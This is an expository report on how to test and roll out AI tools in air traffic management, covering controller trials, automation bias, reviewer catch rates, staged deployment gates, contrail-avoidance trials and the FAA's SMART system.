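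A trial should include failures as well as normal operation. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a 24-minute exercise with more than 15 aircraft present on average and up to three conflicts at once. Controllers had extensive automation for eight minutes, tools like today's for the next eight, and then extensive automation with deliberate malfunctions.

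The number of participants limits what a trial can establish. In the earlier example, the reroutes were worthwhile if East's controllers took up to 20% longer to resolve each conflict, but not if they took 30% longer. Suppose eight controllers take 15% longer on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between them. The standard error is 12 ÷ √8, or 4.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 25%. Because the interval extends past 20%, the trial can't establish whether the reroutes are worthwhile. With 32 controllers and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from 11% to 19%.

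Trials with controllers are too short to measure how often rare events happen. If eight controllers each work for 12 hours without a loss of separation, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still one per 32 controller-hours. A trial of this size can reveal that a change is awkward or tiring, but evidence on rare failures has to come from the methods described earlier.

### Assessing software with a trainee curriculum

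Experts can also judge how well software controls traffic by itself. Carvell and colleagues adapted the five-month basic course at NATS to test this, because the course's requirements come from the British aviation regulator and instructors already know how to grade it. They chose the objectives in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. The assessment covers safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes.

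Developers may run about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, while the final exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. The assessment then takes place in three steps:

1. The program controls traffic in three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each.
2. An instructor watches each run, grades every area on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons.
3. A separate, certified assessor reads all the reports and rates each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

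The assessment has no fixed pass mark. An assessor may overlook an isolated error but not a pattern of errors, and a program has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors would agree by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by software. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This was far higher than when the grades were randomly shuffled, and instructors agreed as much about software as about trainees. But it still leaves considerable room for disagreement, so a provider should not rely on one instructor's grade.

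The written reports record faults that a count of separation losses would miss. In one assessment, Hawk kept every aircraft separated, but the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in the way the course teaches. The developers also revised Hawk after an assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels, and in the next test every aircraft reached its level.

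That improvement may be partly specific to the test. Carvell and colleagues describe one set of three final exercises, and Hawk's developers had seen comments on its first runs before the second round. The exercises also use a fictional sector. Because the software works alone in them, the results indicate whether a program controls traffic properly, but not whether a human controller would work well with it or notice its errors.

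### Expert review of Agent Mallard

Kent and colleagues used a less formal method for Agent Mallard, their rules-based conflict solver. They showed active UK controllers and instructors its conflict categories and ranked manoeuvres, went through example scenarios on the simulator, and asked whether the logic made sense. The experts thought the logic broadly matched familiar reasoning and the manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts shown. Their comments led to changes in the ranking and details of some manoeuvres.

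The account of these sessions doesn't include the number of participants or any scores, so readers can't tell how widely the experts agreed. The developers also presented the scenarios themselves, and reviewers who can follow the logic of each step may still overlook a case that nobody shows them. Kent and colleagues call the results preliminary. They plan to put Mallard through the full NATS-based assessment and compare it with human controllers on the same scenarios.

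Walkthroughs are most useful early, when they can expose an impractical rule before anyone builds a full trial around it. They are less suitable for non-obvious proposals, because an expert may dislike a good plan that is unfamiliar, or approve a bad one because each step looks normal and the harm occurs two sectors away.

### Automation bias

A manager who reviews proposals during live operations has less time than an expert in a walkthrough and sees mostly good suggestions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It can cause errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software gave no warning.

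The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. *Complacency*, or insufficient monitoring of automation, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone does not overcome it. These findings support the FAA's low ranking of procedures and training as safeguards and suggest that a second reviewer may add less protection than expected.

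The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

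There is less evidence from air traffic control. TAPAS, a European research project, tested two AI tools with staff of the Spanish air traffic service ENAIRE. One proposed flow measures a day ahead, and the other detected and resolved conflicts. Each trial lasted three days. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that controllers tended to accept a workable conflict solution even when they would have chosen a different one.

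This means that acceptance does not show agreement. It isn't necessarily automation bias, though, since a different solution may be just as good. Hurter and colleagues' participants were also concerned that controllers who came to trust such a tool might carry out its suggestions without checking them. Some of the students also began to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something else.

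One encouraging result from TAPAS is that the controllers noticed and took over in every run when the researchers made the conflict tool malfunction while it was acting automatically. Valle and colleagues caution that these were well-trained controllers. The participants also worried that years of mainly monitoring would erode the skills they needed to take over, and a three-day trial cannot test whether that would happen.

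### Whether explanations help

Explaining the proposal seems an obvious remedy, particularly when it looks strange. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* distinguishes advice that resembles what the controller would do from advice that the controller can understand. A good non-obvious proposal will differ from the controller's own plan, so at best it will look odd to her but she will understand why the software suggested it.

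The TAPAS flow tool treated each flight as a separate decision-maker that could add up to ten minutes of delay at each step. To explain these choices, it used a decision tree, a simpler model that imitated them and showed which factors mattered. The flow managers found the explanations appropriate but said they would not have time to consult so much detail in operation. They preferred to see the effect on each sector, the total delay and the number of flights affected. They already trusted CASA, whose inner workings they don't see, because it solves their problem.

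The conflict tool gave much less information: the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the expected distance between them and a ranked list of solutions. Controllers considered this enough. Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that detailed explanations are most useful in training. The project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, told the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, that beyond some point explanations become too complex to add value.

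Hurter and colleagues' trial supports the same conclusion. Participants saw either the proposed solution alone, the solution with a map of safe and unsafe paths, or a sequence of pictures that included alternatives. They rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood why the software had chosen the solution. For difficult conflicts, the average rating was 3.44 with all three displays. The experienced controllers unanimously preferred the solution alone, mainly because it let them decide faster.

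However, preference and self-rated understanding do not measure whether a reviewer can recognise bad advice. An explanation may even make bad advice more convincing. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested people supervising drones that explained their actions. Online participants understood 62.5% of the situation when a drone had acted correctly but 23% when it had acted wrongly, and five experts accepted a wrong action. The researchers concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, although comparing right and wrong actions cannot by itself separate the effect of the explanation from that of the error.

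Some evidence also favours explanations. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites research in which people were more likely to become complacent with highly reliable aids, particularly when the aids gave no explanation. For the reroute software, a useful explanation would give the reviewer something to check. For example, "East will have ten aircraft at 14:15, according to the 13:40 forecast" lets her look for newer data, whereas "This route reduces total delay" only repeats the objective.

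### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can protect traffic only if she has enough time to check each proposal. If 200 proposals arrive evenly over 16 hours, she gets one every 4.8 minutes, but if 40 arrive in one stormy hour, she gets one every 90 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, a single reviewer could check only 20 of those 40. The others need a second reviewer or have to expire, because accepting them automatically after a delay would remove the safeguard when traffic is hardest to predict. This limit applies whether or not time pressure also increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that research disagrees on whether it does.

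She also needs information from outside the proposing system, for the same reason the automatic rule check does. A direct feed of current traffic or a call to East's supervisor could reveal an outdated forecast.

A controller who refuses a proposal still needs a plan she can use. The TAPAS flow tool tried to solve all overloads together, so managers had to accept the whole solution or none of it. A manager who objects to one regulation out of twelve might accept it anyway to keep the other eleven. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that a controller must be able to accept, reject or modify a suggestion. If the parts of a plan depend on one another, the software should recalculate the result after each modification. It should also keep a conventional plan ready, such as holding the flights on the ground.

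Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. If managers must justify every refusal in writing but can accept with one click, the procedure favours acceptance. A performance target for delay savings has the same effect, as does an inquiry that blames people only for rejecting good advice. A centre can require the same short record for both decisions and let a reviewer refuse simply because she has not had time to check.

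### How many unsafe proposals get through

Suppose the software makes 200 proposals a day for 25 days, or 5,000 in total, and 2% of them are unsafe. The reviewers' *catch rate* is the share of unsafe proposals they refuse. At a catch rate of 90%, they approve 10 of the 100 unsafe proposals, an average of one every two and a half days. At 60%, they approve 40, which is more than one a day.

An automatic rule check before the review would reduce these numbers. If it removed 80 of the 100 unsafe proposals and reviewers still caught 90% of the remaining 20, two would get through. However, the rules could not detect the faults in those 20, so people may find them harder to spot as well. If reviewers caught only 60% of them, eight would get through.

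The acceptance rate, which is much easier to record, says little about any of this:

| How the reviewers decide | Safe proposals refused | Unsafe proposals accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch 90%, refuse no safe proposals | 0 | 10 | 98.2% |
| Catch 60%, refuse no safe proposals | 0 | 40 | 98.8% |
| Catch 90%, refuse 5% of safe proposals | 245 | 10 | 93.3% |
| Refuse 7% of all proposals at random | 343 | 93 | 93.0% |

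Acceptance rates in the first two rows differ by only 0.6 percentage points, yet one group of reviewers accepts four times as many unsafe proposals. The last two groups accept almost the same share, although one examines the proposals carefully and the other does not examine them at all. A high acceptance rate therefore proves neither that the software is good nor that reviewers are complacent. Reviewers may be accepting proposals unchecked, or they may be checking carefully and finding that the software is nearly always right.

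### Measuring the catch rate

To measure the catch rate, the centre needs proposals it already knows are unsafe. Testers can mix these with ordinary proposals in a simulation and count how many of the unsafe ones the reviewers refuse. They should never do this in live operation, where a missed fault would affect real aircraft.

The faults should resemble those that could reach a reviewer in practice, so each has to pass the automatic rule check first. Experts who are not taking part should agree beforehand that each one is unsafe. Suppose the testers insert 25 faults of each of four types:

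| Fault | Inserted | Caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outdated forecast | 25 | 25 |
| Several reroutes that arrive together | 25 | 25 |
| Overload two sectors later | 25 | 24 |
| Reroute across East's main stream | 25 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The overall rate is 90%, but the rate for reroutes across the main stream is only 64%. If most of the software's real faults were of that type, 90% would be far too high. The centre could respond by lowering the capacity for crossing traffic or adding a display that shows where the streams meet.

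The measured catch rate is also subject to sampling error. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their overall catch rate is about 83% to 94%, so between 6 and 17 of the 100 unsafe proposals in the earlier example could get through. If they catch 18 of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%. Both calculations treat every decision as independent, and the uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers make most of the mistakes.

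Inserting faults at a higher rate than is realistic shortens the test but is likely to overstate the catch rate. At three minutes per proposal, a test with 100 faults takes 250 hours of review (5,000 proposals) at the realistic rate of 2%, and 25 hours (500 proposals) at 20%. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Reviewers who meet a fault in every fifth proposal will probably be more alert than those who meet one in fifty. The centre could run some sessions at the realistic rate to estimate the difference in catch rate.

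A reviewer may miss a fault because of automation bias or because she doesn't know how to recognise it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes how to separate these causes by recording a person's judgment before the advice appears and counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer. For reroutes, a manager would first choose her own plan and then see the software's. If she often abandons a safe plan for an unsafe one, the way she receives the advice needs to change. If her own plan has the same fault, she needs better information or training. Choosing a plan first takes time and may make her more careful, so testers should also measure the share of faults managers catch under the procedure they will use in operation.

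The centre should repeat the test whenever the software improves substantially. If the share of unsafe proposals falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number in every 5,000 falls from 100 to 25. But reviewers will also see unsafe proposals less often and may check less carefully. If their catch rate dropped from 90% to 60%, 10 unsafe proposals would get through, the same number as before the improvement.

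## Introducing a change in stages

Managers who catch 90% of unsafe reroutes in a simulator may catch fewer in a busy control centre, and live traffic can go wrong in ways that no simulation includes. A provider can limit the harm by introducing the change gradually. Each step needs a *stage gate*, a condition fixed in advance that the change must meet before the provider widens its use.

### The five stages

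| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who is exposed | What opens the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Proposals that break rules; poor results on known difficult days | Faults in live data; reactions of staff and airlines | Nobody | No extra overloads on days withheld from the developers |
| Shadow mode | Late data, slow calculations, forecast errors | What traffic would have done if flights had followed the proposals | Nobody, if managers can't see the proposals | A low rate of harmful proposals over enough cases |
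| Advisory use in a limited area and period | How reviewers use proposals; what happens to the flights that follow them | Rare accidents; other seasons and sectors | Flights and controllers in the trial area | Less delay than a comparison group, without more overloads |
| Wider use | Effects between sectors; airlines' responses | Slow changes over several years | A growing share of traffic | Similar results in each new area |
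| Routine use with monitoring | Gradual deterioration; some rare events | What would happen without the software, unless some days go without it | All traffic in the area | None, but an alarm can send the software back to an earlier stage |

In *shadow mode*, the software runs on live data, but its outputs don't affect real aircraft. In *advisory use*, a person must accept each proposal before it takes effect. The FAA planned to begin SMART's rollout with a pilot project at three major airports around Washington, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

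Some changes can't go through every stage. For example, controllers can't accept or refuse a new sector boundary flight by flight, but a centre could start by using the boundary only at night. Because a permanent boundary takes months to reverse, the provider needs stronger evidence from the early stages.

The European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM) covers the research that comes before live use. *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)* (Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco, 2006) describes it as a standard for all European research projects in air traffic management. Earlier projects often worked independently, set their objectives inconsistently and gave decision-makers too little clear information (ATC Network, *ATC Special Bulletin Series*, 2022).

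E-OCVM concentrates on three phases. V1 defines the scope of a concept, V2 tests whether it is feasible, and V3 covers development and integration before industrial production. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking (2015), the body responsible for Europe's air traffic research programme, a concept that reaches V3 maturity is ready for industry to make into a product. Simulation, replay and shadow mode fit into these phases. The method is less helpful for the later gates, when a working product is already affecting traffic. It was last updated in 2010, and ATC Network considers its fundamentals sound but notes that AI has since changed the systems it has to cover.

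### What shadow mode can and cannot test

Shadow mode tests a system under live conditions, which are harder than a replay. Radar data can arrive late, an airline can change a flight plan during the calculation, and a proposal may be ready only after the aircraft has left. Engineers can measure these problems directly and compare the forecasts behind the proposals with the actual traffic.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that real aircraft do not follow the proposals. Suppose that at 13:40 the software proposes moving one flight from West to East, where it expects nine aircraft in the quarter-hour from 14:15. Nobody acts on the proposal, and ten aircraft enter East. Adding the flight that would have been moved gives eleven, so the proposal seems to have been harmful.

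But one of those ten aircraft was in East only because West was overloaded and West's controller had sent it there. If the flight had taken the proposed route, West might have had room for that aircraft, and East would then have received ten. The records can't show what would have happened, so analysts have to simulate it.

Evaluators can simulate the effects of accepted proposals in two ways. Resetting the simulation to the real traffic before each new proposal gives errors little time to grow, but it never shows the combined effect of 20 accepted proposals. Letting the simulated traffic continue under the software's control shows the combined effects, but the traffic drifts further from reality and the result depends more on the simulator. Using both methods would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of method. The baseline has to come from the same simulator, run with the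 traffic managers' actual decisions.

### Project Bluebird's planned shadow trial

Project Bluebird, which built the UK digital twin, planned a shadow trial for 2026. Its principal investigator, Richard Cannon of NATS, described the plan to Karp and Iannotta of the magazine Aerospace America. An AI agent would receive live information about real aircraft and send instructions to their simulated counterparts in the twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the Swanwick controllers handling the real traffic. Data would only flow out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect operations there.

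In preparation, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the traffic above it. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising, but the controllers pointed out unrealistic details in the digital twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

A short search found no report that the live trial has taken place. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said the team was developing the twin's ability to handle live data. NATS's March 2026 update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, does not mention a shadow trial. The project was due to end in 2026, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. An account published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic services, refers to a "live trial" that Bluebird's agents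 failed, but this was their first attempt at the exams for trainee controllers.

If the trial goes ahead, its results will depend heavily on the twin. After the agent's first few instructions, the simulated aircraft will be in different places from the real ones, so the agent and the controllers will be solving different problems. Comparing their instructions one by one would make little sense. The researchers could still compare totals, such as the number of instructions or the extra distance flown, if they allow for the twin's errors.

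### Measuring benefit with a comparison group

Once flights follow the proposals, the provider can measure real delay, but it still needs to know what the delay would have been without the software. A comparison with the previous year could reflect a difference in weather. If managers choose when to use the software, they may choose quiet days, when delay is low anyway. Choosing at random when to use the software avoids both problems.

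For the West and East reroutes, the centre should assign the software to whole days, not single flights. A reroute also helps the flights that stay in West, so comparing flights within the same afternoon would hide part of the benefit. It could also hide harm to other flights in East. The centre can pair days, such as two consecutive Tuesdays, and toss a coin to decide which one uses the software.

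The number of days needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the usual 5% significance level, is about

15.7 × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of daily average delay and *d* is the saving. If *s* is 3 minutes and *d* is 0.9 minutes, the centre needs 174 days in each group, or almost a year in total. If analysts can halve *s* by adjusting for weather and traffic volume, 44 days in each group are enough. That makes 88 days in total, close to the 90 the FAA planned for evaluating SMART.

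The main comparison should include every day assigned to the software, even days when managers refused most proposals. Leaving out those days would bring back the bias, since managers may refuse more proposals when traffic is difficult.

### Contrail avoidance over Maastricht

Trials of contrail avoidance show how these principles work with real flights. A contrail is a trail of ice crystals behind an aircraft, and one that persists can trap heat. Software forecasts where persistent contrails will form, and flights change altitude or route slightly to avoid those areas. The trials aim to reduce warming rather than improve safety, but they have the same problems with assignment and compliance.

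Eurocontrol's control centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, ran a contrail prevention trial with DLR, the German aerospace centre, from January to October 2021. Ehrmanntraut, Sitova and colleagues describe it in *Operational Live-Trial for Contrail Prevention at the Maastricht Upper Area Control*. Controllers could move flights 2,000 feet up or down on every other calendar day, and the days in between served as the comparison.

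Controllers moved 212 aircraft. DLR then checked satellite images for contrails in each sector at each hour. Where the forecast had predicted persistent contrails, they appeared in 44.9% of 985 cases on ordinary days and 21.7% of 23 cases on avoidance days. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 41 percentage points.

The 23 cases are a serious weakness, both because they are few and because of how other cases were excluded. Ehrmanntraut and colleagues say that many cases dropped out because controllers could not move every aircraft or because the humid layer was too thick to avoid. Predicted contrails made up 29% of the cases analysed on ordinary days but less than 1% on avoidance days. Alternating the days was fair, but these exclusions may have removed the hardest cases from the avoidance days only. The result supports the idea that small altitude changes can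 prevent contrails, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

Traffic was so low during the trial, which took place in the pandemic, that Ehrmanntraut and colleagues could not say how avoidance would affect airspace capacity, a question that matters for widening use. When they wrote their account, the centre was running real-time simulations with controllers to find out. The satellite analysis also took so long that nobody received feedback during the trial. A safety gate would need faster results, because managers must learn of a problem in time to stop.

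### Contrail avoidance at American Airlines

Google and American Airlines began with 70 flights over six months. Flights on which pilots used the AI forecasts produced 54% less contrail distance than flights on which they did not, according to The Business Travel Magazine. A much larger trial followed from January to May 2025. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, fixed its start and end dates beforehand and assigned flights as follows:

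1. Every two to three weeks, they randomly assigned each pair of cities with a flight from the United States to Europe to treatment or control. There were 28 pairs in all.
2. The planning software forecast the contrail warming of each flight. Only flights above a threshold, equivalent to ten tonnes of carbon dioxide, entered the trial.
3. For treatment flights, it offered the airline's dispatcher an additional plan that took contrails into account.
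4. The dispatcher could send this plan to the crew or use an ordinary one.

The control group had 1,172 flights. Compared with it, the treatment flights had these reductions in contrail distance per kilometre flown, adjusted for aircraft type:

| Treatment flights included | Number | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% | 2.1% to 20.3% |
| Those whose dispatcher released the avoidance plan | 190 | 29.5% | 9.7% to 46.0% |
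| Those that also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% | 47.1% to 75.3% |

Dispatchers released the avoidance plan for 15.4% of treatment flights, and 9.1% flew it as planned. (Sankar and colleagues give the second figure as 7.8%, which does not match their count of 112 flights.)

The 62% reduction is an estimate for flights that followed the avoidance plan, but dispatchers and crews chose which flights did. Dispatchers said they used avoidance plans less when they were busy, and the bad weather that keeps them busy may also affect contrails. As a check, Sankar and colleagues compared the forecast contrails on each flown route with those on an ordinary plan for the same flight. This gave a reduction of 49%, with a confidence interval that overlapped the one for the 62% estimate.

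The 11.6% reduction is the fairer measure of the whole programme, but flights with a released plan account for only about half of it. These 190 flights made up 15.4% of the treatment group and had a contrail rate 36% below the control group's before adjustment, which gives a reduction of about 5.6% across the group. The other treatment flights used ordinary plans, so their lower rate may be due to chance or to differences in route and weather.

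When researchers assign whole routes for weeks at a time, treatment and control flights are likely to differ by chance. In one trial, 74% of control flights used Boeing 777s, but only 50% of treatment flights did. Treatment flights seemed to burn 7.2% less fuel before adjusting for this difference, but only 0.55% less afterwards.

The significance test also treated every flight as independent, although flights on the same route in the same fortnight share much of their weather. If each block contained 12 flights and the results within a block had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as large. The p-value, the probability of such a favourable result if the software had no effect, would then rise from 0.011 to about 0.06.

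Low compliance had several practical causes. Dispatchers disliked plans with mid-flight climbs and descents. The software feature that helps flights follow the organised Atlantic tracks did not work with avoidance plans, and the display showed contrail regions from above but not from the side. In two or three cases, a dispatcher edited an avoidance plan without realising that the change sent it through the region it was meant to avoid. A replay or shadow mode would not have revealed most of these problems.

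In the open peer review of *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, one referee accepted the measurement of contrail cover but rejected the estimates of warming because they used average conditions rather than the weather on the day. The researchers replied in July 2026 that they had added a second estimate based on weather forecasts, which gave an 83% reduction in warming for flights that followed the plan, compared with 69% in the first version. The referee also doubted whether the method would work in congested airspace, a question the researchers left to future work.

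American Airlines has not yet made contrail avoidance a routine part of flight planning, according to Newser's *American Airlines Now Using AI to Keep Climate Honest*. Compliance can be much higher elsewhere. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* reports that more than 80 of about 100 targeted Cathay Pacific flights followed avoidance routes.

The next step is a trial across a whole airspace, Operation Blue Skies, which the British government and Google launched in August 2026. Controllers will move some flights by up to 2,000 feet over the eastern North Atlantic on 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters. They will move hundreds of the roughly 10,000 flights that pass through during the tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (2026). The tests will run in the evening and at night, when traffic is lighter,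 so good results might not apply to busy periods. Imperial College London will assess the effects independently, The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026) reports.

### A gate plan for the West and East reroutes

Suppose the centre has made East's capacity a hard constraint in the search, and the reroutes no longer cause extra overloads in simulation. Suppose also that the safety panel has approved the reroutes only for flights still on the ground and only when East has no storms. The centre could then use the following plan. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real provider would derive them from its own safety criteria.

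| Stage | Duration | Minimum number of cases | Gate |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Replay | 40 days without storms, 10 with | 8,000 proposals | No more overloads than before in any sector; no proposals during storms |
| Shadow mode | 60 days without storms | 12,000 proposals | At most 6 proposals would have overloaded a sector |
| Advisory use, noon to 20:00 | 90 days without storms, with the software in use on 45 | 4,500 proposals | A measurable fall in delay; at most 5 more overloaded quarter-hours in East than on the other 45 days |
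| Wider use | 12 months | 4,500 proposals for each new pair of sectors | The same limits for each pair |
| Routine use | No fixed end | None | Monthly review |

The shadow limit tests whether fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is harmful. At exactly that rate, the centre would expect 12 harmful proposals among 12,000 and would have about a 5% chance of seeing six or fewer. The calculation assumes the cases are independent, so the centre should also look for harmful proposals that cluster on a few days.

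In the advisory stage, if East normally has one overloaded quarter-hour a day between noon and 20:00, each group of 45 days would have about 45 overloaded quarter-hours when the software made no difference. Software that raised the rate by half would have only about a 5% chance of passing, while harmless software would pass about 72% of the time. A 10% rise could easily go unnoticed, which is one reason to keep measuring during wider use.

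The centre should use the override rate, the share of proposals that managers refuse or modify, to decide when to investigate, not as a pass mark. It might investigate if the rate falls below 2% or rises above 20%. A low rate could mean excellent software or careless review, so the centre would repeat the test in a simulator with deliberately faulty proposals. A high rate could mean that the proposals are impractical, as some were for American's dispatchers.

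The centre would suspend the trial if:

- an accepted reroute contributes to a loss of separation;
- the rule check lets through a proposal that breaks a fixed rule;
- the traffic forecast stops updating and the software does not switch itself off;
- East has five or more overloaded quarter-hours in one day.

With an average of one a day, five or more would occur by chance in a single day about once in 270 days. The last rule would therefore rarely stop a harmless trial, but it would quickly stop one with a serious fault.

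Someone also needs the authority to stop the rollout. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical advisory trial in one London sector, with a dedicated safety officer, a record of every recommendation and response, and a board that can halt the trial. It notes that no such trial has set a precedent for the board's criteria. In the West and East plan, any supervisor on duty could stop the software without giving a reason, but only the manager who accepted the risk could restart it.

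Returning to the old procedure takes more than switching off the software, because some flights have already changed their plans. The centre could do it in this order:

1. Block new proposals and cancel any that no manager has accepted.
2. Leave airborne flights on their new routes unless a controller sees a reason to move them.
3. Recount the traffic in West and East, and return flights still on the ground to their old routes only if West has room.
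4. Hold the remaining flights or apply a regulation, as managers did before.
5. Tell the neighbouring centres and the airlines.

Staff should practise the procedure before advisory use begins. The 45 days without the software also help, because managers keep using the skills they would need if it failed.

### Widening early and the cost of delay

A centre with good results after 30 days may want to use the software everywhere. This would end the comparison, because no days or sectors would be left without the software. The centre would then have no direct way to tell whether later improvements came from the software or from better weather or lighter traffic. An undiscovered fault would also affect many sectors at once.

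Stopping a trial when the results look good also creates a statistical bias. If the software has no effect and analysts test for a difference five times during the trial, each time at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test finds a difference is about 14%. Analysts can correct for this by using stricter thresholds at each early test, but they have to set those thresholds before the trial.

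A provider also loses the benefits of a change while it waits. If the software would save 0.9 minutes on each of a region's 4,000 daily flights, a 90-day delay loses 5,400 hours of savings. Each winter without contrail avoidance adds warming, and the Blue Skies airspace alone accounts for about 5% of the global contrail total, according to The National. The case for moving faster is strongest when the change makes flying safer, since delay leaves passengers exposed to a risk the provider could have reduced.

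The argument is weaker for the reroute software, because the software saves a few minutes of delay and a mistake could overload a controller. The centre can also reduce the benefit lost by waiting, and still have a comparison, by adding new pairs of sectors in random order during the year of wider use. It compares the pairs that have started with those still waiting, and all of them receive the software by the end.

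Some evidence takes time to gather, even if the centre wants to move quickly. A trial from April to June can't show how the software performs with winter winds or holiday traffic. Airlines may also need a season to adjust their schedules in response to the change.

### Monitoring after approval

The centre should keep monitoring the outcomes it checked at the earlier gates, because conditions change even when the software stays the same. If East normally has 30 overloaded quarter-hours a month, an alarm set at 42 would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose by half, to 45, the alarm would go off in about 70% of months, so the centre would probably notice within two months.

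Some problems appear earlier, in the data the software receives. Assurance Platform points out that radar gaps or outdated flight plans could make recommendations unreliable without this being obvious to the controller. The centre can track the age of each forecast, its average error, and the share of proposals that fill a sector to its limit. It can also work without the software on one randomly chosen day in 20. This gives up about 5% of the benefit but provides a small comparison group and keeps the old procedure in use.

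When the software is updated, evidence about the old version may no longer apply. In Assurance Platform's imagined trial, the agent is frozen and engineers record which version is in use. The Maastricht trial was less strict. Partway through, the team lowered the humidity threshold for predicting persistent contrails from 100% to 98%, to correct a bias in the forecasts. The change was reasonable, but the published results combine data from days before and after it.

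The centre should decide in advance which changes require new approval and how far back each one sends the software:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, same proposals | Test with reviewers |
| Retrained model or new weights in the objective | Replay and shadow mode, then a short period of advisory use |
| New source of traffic or weather forecasts | Replay, shadow mode and tests of the rule check |
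| New sector boundary, capacity or staffing level | Safety analysis and all stages from replay |
| Use in storms or for aircraft in flight | The whole procedure, starting with the safety requirement |
| Monitoring alarm or serious incident | Suspension, then whatever the cause requires |

Approving a model update can take less time than the first approval. The centre can run the new version in shadow mode beside the approved one and examine only the proposals that differ. If 95% are identical, about 10 of the 200 daily proposals differ, or 300 in 30 days. If experts find none of the 300 harmful, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of differing proposals that are harmful, which is one in 2,000 of all proposals. The old version should stay installed until the new one has passed its period of advisory use, so that staff can switch back within minutes.

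## Judging the FAA's SMART deployment

The FAA put SMART into live use less than four months after choosing a supplier, and extended it to every regional centre 50 days later. The public record consists mostly of official statements, press reports and letters from Congress. It allows a comparison of the deployment with the steps described so far, but the FAA may have done checks it has not published.

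### What SMART does and who decides

In June 2026, Air Space Intelligence won a 12-year, $875 million contract to supply SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow software. MeriTalk reports that Bedford told Congress the FAA chose SMART as a part it could test with airlines while the larger system was still in development. Air Space Intelligence had made AI-based software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers before winning the contract, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

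Much of SMART's expected benefit comes during storms. The FAA now closes large rectangular areas around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART predicts how the weather will develop so that planners can use more of the open airspace, according to an FAA fact sheet quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that the software uses predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. It is therefore unlikely to invent facts as a chatbot can, but its forecasts can still be wrong. Public descriptions do not explain how it searches for routes or whether it treats sector capacity as a hard constraint.

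FAA specialists, who staff an operations centre around the clock, send a recommended reroute to the national command centre. It then goes to the local facility, where managers accept or reject it. If they accept it, the reroute goes to the airline, which can still decline it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

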